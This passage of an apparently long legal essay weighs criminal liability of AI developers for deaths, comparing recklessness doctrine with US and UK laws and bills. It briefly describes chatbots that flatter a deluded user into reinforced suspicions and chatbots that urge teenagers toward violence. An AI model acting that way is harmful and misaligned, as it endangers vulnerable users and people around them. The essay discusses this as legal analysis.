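As with the lives-saved defence for automated cars, however, benefits can justify a risk only if getting them requires taking it. The benefits of AI may justify building it, but not testing hacking agents in an environment that nobody had checked, because a company can check the environment first and still get the same benefits. The reply also weakens as the possible harm grows. Curing a disease is an enormous benefit, but it is a poor reason to take a serious chance of killing everyone if a slower approach would probably cure it too.

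Some people in the industry also say that someone else will build dangerous AI if they don't. The advocacy groups reject this in their complaint, writing that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable (quoted in Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They are right that it is a poor defence to recklessness. Malone could not have excused himself by saying that another boy in the dairy store would have pulled the trigger. A company could still reasonably argue that the danger is lower if the most careful developer stays in the lead, but that is a claim about the benefits of its conduct and needs evidence.

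The companies' best reply is that nobody knows how likely their systems are to cause a catastrophe, whereas anyone could count the five chambers in Malone's revolver. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent, but individual answers varied widely, and no one can check them against past cases.

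Uncertainty about the exact odds is not a complete defence. Someone who picks up a strange revolver, sees at least one cartridge and pulls the trigger without counting the chambers is still reckless. But a prosecutor has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a substantial risk existed, and a defendant could call respected experts to testify that it did not. Their testimony could defeat the charge even against an executive who believed his own high estimate of the risk. If the experts were right, he would be like a man who points an unloaded gun believing it is loaded, which is not reckless endangerment under *Trowbridge*.

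## Laws and bills that would settle the question

Legislators can create an offence that requires no proof of malice, or they can shield developers so that the case never reaches a jury. Neither approach requires them to decide whether releasing an AI model is like playing Russian roulette with other people's lives. As of early December 2026, no American state appears to have done either for deaths caused by AI. Britain has had a homicide offence for companies since 2008, though Parliament did not design it for AI.

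| Law or bill | Who is covered | Fault required | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida proposal | Companies that own, control or distribute the AI | Not stated | Fines, payments to victims, monitoring, suspension of business | No bill drafted in September 2026 |
| Tennessee SB 1493, first version | People and companies that train AI | Knowledge | 15 to 60 years in prison for individuals | Replaced by a study |
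| GUARD Act (federal) | Anyone who makes the chatbot available | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Fine of up to $250,000 per offence | Approved by a Senate committee |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Frontier developers, whom it would shield | Shield lost for intent or recklessness | None | Stalled in May 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Breach of safety duties | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | In force |
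| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Breach of safety duties | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| UK corporate manslaughter law (2007) | Organisations only | Gross breach of a duty of care | Unlimited fine | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act (2024) | Companies behind self-driving cars, and a named individual | False or withheld safety information | Fines and prison | Not yet fully in force |

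A new offence would apply only to conduct after it took effect. Ford benefited from that rule in the Pinto trial, and OpenAI would benefit from it if Florida passed such a law in response to the shooting at Florida State University.

### Florida's proposal

On 8 September 2026, James Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general investigating OpenAI, proposed penalties for any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that "participates in a crime", according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The proposal would let courts suspend a guilty company's activity in the state. A Pennsylvania appeal court struck out a similar ban on the Pi Delta Psi fraternity because no statute authorised it.

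Perry's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reported that Uthmeier's office had not drafted a bill. The office also had not specified what prosecutors would have to prove about a company's knowledge or intent, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). The law's effect would depend largely on that requirement. Requiring proof that a manager knew of the danger and ignored it would add little to manslaughter except new penalties. If prosecutors had to show only that a chatbot contributed to a crime, they could convict a company even if nobody there had been careless.

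"Participates" is just as unclear. A chatbot that tells a gunman when a building is busy has arguably participated in his crime, even if he already knew the answer. A broad reading would spare prosecutors the causation problem that weakens the case against OpenAI, but it would also punish companies for help that made no difference.

The word "distributes" might cover a shop that sells phones with a chatbot installed. The proposal could also apply to social media companies, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026). Legislators cannot consider a bill before the regular session in March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

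### Offences for training or releasing a dangerous chatbot

Tennessee's legislature considered a much harsher law. As introduced in December 2025, SB 1493 would have made it a crime to "knowingly train" AI to encourage or support suicide or criminal homicide, according to the text published by PPC Land (2026). LegiList's *HB 1455*, a summary of the matching House bill, says this would have been a Class A felony for both individuals and companies. Second-degree murder is also a Class A felony in Tennessee, but the offense in the bill did not require a death.

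The offence, though severe, would have missed most dangerous developers, because no serious AI company trains its model to encourage murder. The more likely danger is the one Suzanne Adams's heirs allege, in which a model trained to please its users reinforces a deluded man's suspicions. A developer could know about that side effect and still truthfully say that it had trained the model to do something else.

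The bill also covered much harmless conduct, such as training AI to provide emotional support. The National Law Review objected that it turned ordinary chatbot features into serious felonies. Legislators removed the offences, and the version that became law in May 2026 only orders a state commission to study AI and report by the end of January 2027, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493*.

The GUARD Act, a federal bill, is better designed. Its original text, reproduced by Bill Sponsor, would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it encourages suicide or imminent violence. An amended version focuses on chatbots that induce minors to kill or injure themselves or to carry out "other unlawful physical violence" (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children From AI Chatbots Approved*). The Senate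 Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), but it does not appear to have become law.

Under the bill, prosecutors would not have to prove that the chatbot caused a death or that anyone at the company knew about a particular user, which are two of the hardest parts of a homicide case. They could build most of their case from a test report showing that the chatbot urges teenagers to attack people and proof that a manager read the report and released the chatbot anyway.

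It would still have done little about the shooting at Florida State University. The suspect, Phoenix Ikner, was an adult, and OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT gave him facts and did not encourage him. Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* reports a fine of $250,000 per offence. Even that amount is small for a large developer, unless a court counts each conversation as a separate offence.

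Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* argues that the criminal standard is vague. Knowledge and reckless disregard are familiar concepts in criminal law, but "encourages" is harder to apply because juries might disagree about whether a chatbot that helps a child write a violent story is encouraging violence.

### The Illinois shield

Illinois considered protecting developers instead. Under SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause", provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention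 in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The bill would have made very little difference to a prosecutor relying on *Malone*. It does not say whether "liable" includes criminal liability, but even if the word does, the shield would not cover a reckless developer. Victims' families had the most to lose, because their lawsuits usually don't depend on recklessness.

The shield's limits would have produced some strange results. It might have protected a developer whose system negligently killed 100 people, but would not have protected one whose system killed 99. It would not have applied if a user planned a massacre with a chatbot and shot 100 people with ordinary guns, because a human did the shooting. A developer also had to follow its safety protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so it could have stopped monitoring the model the day after release and kept the shield,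 unless stopping was reckless.

OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". That description doesn't quite fit, because the bill left reckless developers exposed to liability, and in Illinois, as in Pennsylvania, an unintended killing generally has to be reckless before anyone goes to jail for it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, made the more accurate criticism that companies engaged in very dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind.

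In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's liability shield and had backed the bill for other reasons (Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). The bill missed a deadline later that month and went back to the Senate's Assignments committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). It does not appear to have moved since.

### Safety laws without a homicide offence

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Both let the state's attorney general seek civil penalties, but neither creates a homicide offence.

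Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in place of the shield. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first to require independent safety audits. The law takes effect in January 2027, requires audits from 2028, and gives victims no right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

Under SB 53, the penalty depends on which duty the developer broke, not on how many people died. A developer that followed an honest but inadequate framework could release a model that killed sixty people and owe nothing under this law, while another could owe a million dollars for failing to report an incident that hurt far fewer people.

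These laws could still help a homicide prosecutor, because an audit or incident report is evidence of what the executives who read it knew. But the reporting duties cover catastrophic risks and loss of control, so SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone about Jesse Van Rootselaar, the user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge.

### Federal law and federal prosecutors

Congress could override some of these state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

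The draft federal bill targets state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A murder statute is not a law on AI development in the ordinary sense, so it would probably survive pre-emption, depending on the final wording. An offence aimed at how companies train their models, like the one in Tennessee's first version, would be much easier to challenge. Florida's proposal might also be vulnerable because it ties liability to control over design and training.

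The dispute over federal attempts to displace state AI laws is unresolved. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that EPIC was still contesting those attempts. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections, though she thinks a federal standard is possible.

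Federal prosecutors can also limit liability by declining to bring charges. In August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, defended the developers of neutral tools and said that "merely writing code, without ill intent, is not a crime".

Galeotti was speaking to the digital-asset industry in Wyoming, two weeks after a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm was a developer of Tornado Cash, software that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Much of Tornado Cash runs on a blockchain where its developers can no longer change it, whereas OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can close a user's account. It is also debatable whether a chatbot is a neutral tool, because generative AI, as Just Security points out, blurs the line between a tool and an independent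 actor.

An AI company should not rely heavily on Galeotti's remarks. They described how one department meant to use its discretion, and a later official can change that approach. States also prosecute most homicides.

### Britain's corporate manslaughter law

Before 2008, English courts could convict a company of manslaughter only if a very senior person in it was also guilty, which is why the case over the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry collapsed. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed that requirement. An organisation is now guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected. Senior management's part in organising the activities must also be a substantial element of the breach.

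Suppose an AI company's testers discover that a medical system sometimes recommends fatal doses. Senior managers never set up a way for test results to reach the people who approve releases, so the system goes on sale and a patient dies. In Pennsylvania, perhaps nobody was reckless, because the people who approved the release didn't know about the danger. In Britain, the managers' failure to set up a way to share the results could itself be the core of the crime.

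Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe would have been a good test of such a law, because investigators blamed it partly on Uber's safety culture. Under the 2007 Act, a jury may consider attitudes and accepted practices within the company that encouraged a breach of health and safety law.

The Act would be much less useful against a developer whose user commits murder. Prosecutors must show that the company owed the victim a duty of care, and English judges seldom impose a duty to protect people from a stranger's crime. They also take a strict view of causation. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who supplied heroin had not caused the death of an adult who freely chose to inject it. An English court might have acquitted Max Feinberg on similar reasoning. A user who decides to shoot someone chooses at least as freely as a man who injects himself.

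Most of the companies convicted under the Act so far have been small or medium-sized. The first, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, had eight employees. Senior managers in a firm of that size usually organise the dangerous work themselves, but in a large company prosecutors still have to connect the failure to senior management.

### Safety information about self-driving cars

Parliament took a narrower approach in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A company that puts a self-driving car on British roads commits an offence if it gives the regulator false information relevant to safety or withholds such information. The offence becomes more serious if someone is killed or badly hurt in the kind of incident the information concerned. The company must also name an individual responsible for the information, and prosecutors can charge that person.

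American prosecutors had to treat Boeing's lies about its flight-control software as fraud, because they had no offence that connected the lies to the deaths. The British offence makes that connection without requiring proof that anyone at the company expected a death. It would not cover a company that told the regulator everything and then sold a dangerous car, but the regulator would have had the chance to stop the sale.

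The Act also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself. That person becomes responsible again once the car has signalled them to take over and allowed enough time to do so. The rule would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, who was supervising a test car, or Kevin Aziz Riad, who was required to supervise Tesla's Autopilot. Ministers said in 2025 that they aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

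This is probably the best model for frontier AI. A legislature could require developers to run certain tests and hand over the results before a release. It could then punish any developer that hid a result, with a heavier sentence if someone died from the danger that the result revealed. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company hid the result, which is much easier than proving that a manager consciously accepted an extremely high risk of death. The tests would have to be compulsory, because otherwise a company could avoid the offence by not running them.

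### Arguments over new offences

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch consider harms that an AI system causes when no human is criminally to blame. They argue that there is a coherent case for convicting the system itself, as courts convict corporations, but they reject the idea because it would have serious drawbacks and require radical changes to the law. They prefer modest changes to offences aimed at people, combined with broader civil liability.

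*Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (2023), by Alice Giannini and Jonathan Kwik, examines one such change in a study of criminal negligence, AI and autonomous vehicles. A negligence offence would cover a developer that never tested its system and so never learned that it could kill. But a jury would need to know what a reasonable developer does, and there may be no settled answer in a field that changes every few months. An offence alone may also not be enough, since Arizona already had a negligence offence when a prosecutor declined to charge Uber.

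The main objection is that the threat of prison would deter useful work. Suppose a medical chatbot would prevent 500 deaths a year and cause five. If its managers withdraw it because they fear prosecution over the five deaths, 495 more people die each year. This is a good argument against a broad offence of causing death with AI, but a weak one against punishing a company that hides a failed test, since no patient benefits from the secrecy.

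Broader civil liability would frighten developers less than criminal liability. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, would classify AI systems as products so that injured people could sue over them, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office. Lawsuits compensate families, unlike fines paid to the state. But a rich company can treat damages as a business expense, and someone who has knowingly accepted a stranger's death arguably deserves a harsher penalty than damages.

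Critics also worry that junior staff would be the ones prosecuted under new offences. Negligence is easiest to prove against the person who made the last mistake, who is seldom an executive. The 2007 Act avoids this by applying only to organisations, though prosecutors can still charge individuals with ordinary manslaughter.

Legislators could go to the other extreme and hold senior executives responsible for whatever their systems do, but in the United States that would raise a constitutional problem. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that due process generally forbids punishing someone without "some form of personal blameworthiness", and that holding a responsible position isn't enough.

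Naming a responsible individual, as the 2024 Act does, is a reasonable compromise if that person has real power. Otherwise, a company could give the title to a compliance officer who sees the test results but cannot delay a release, and that officer would take the blame for someone else's decision.
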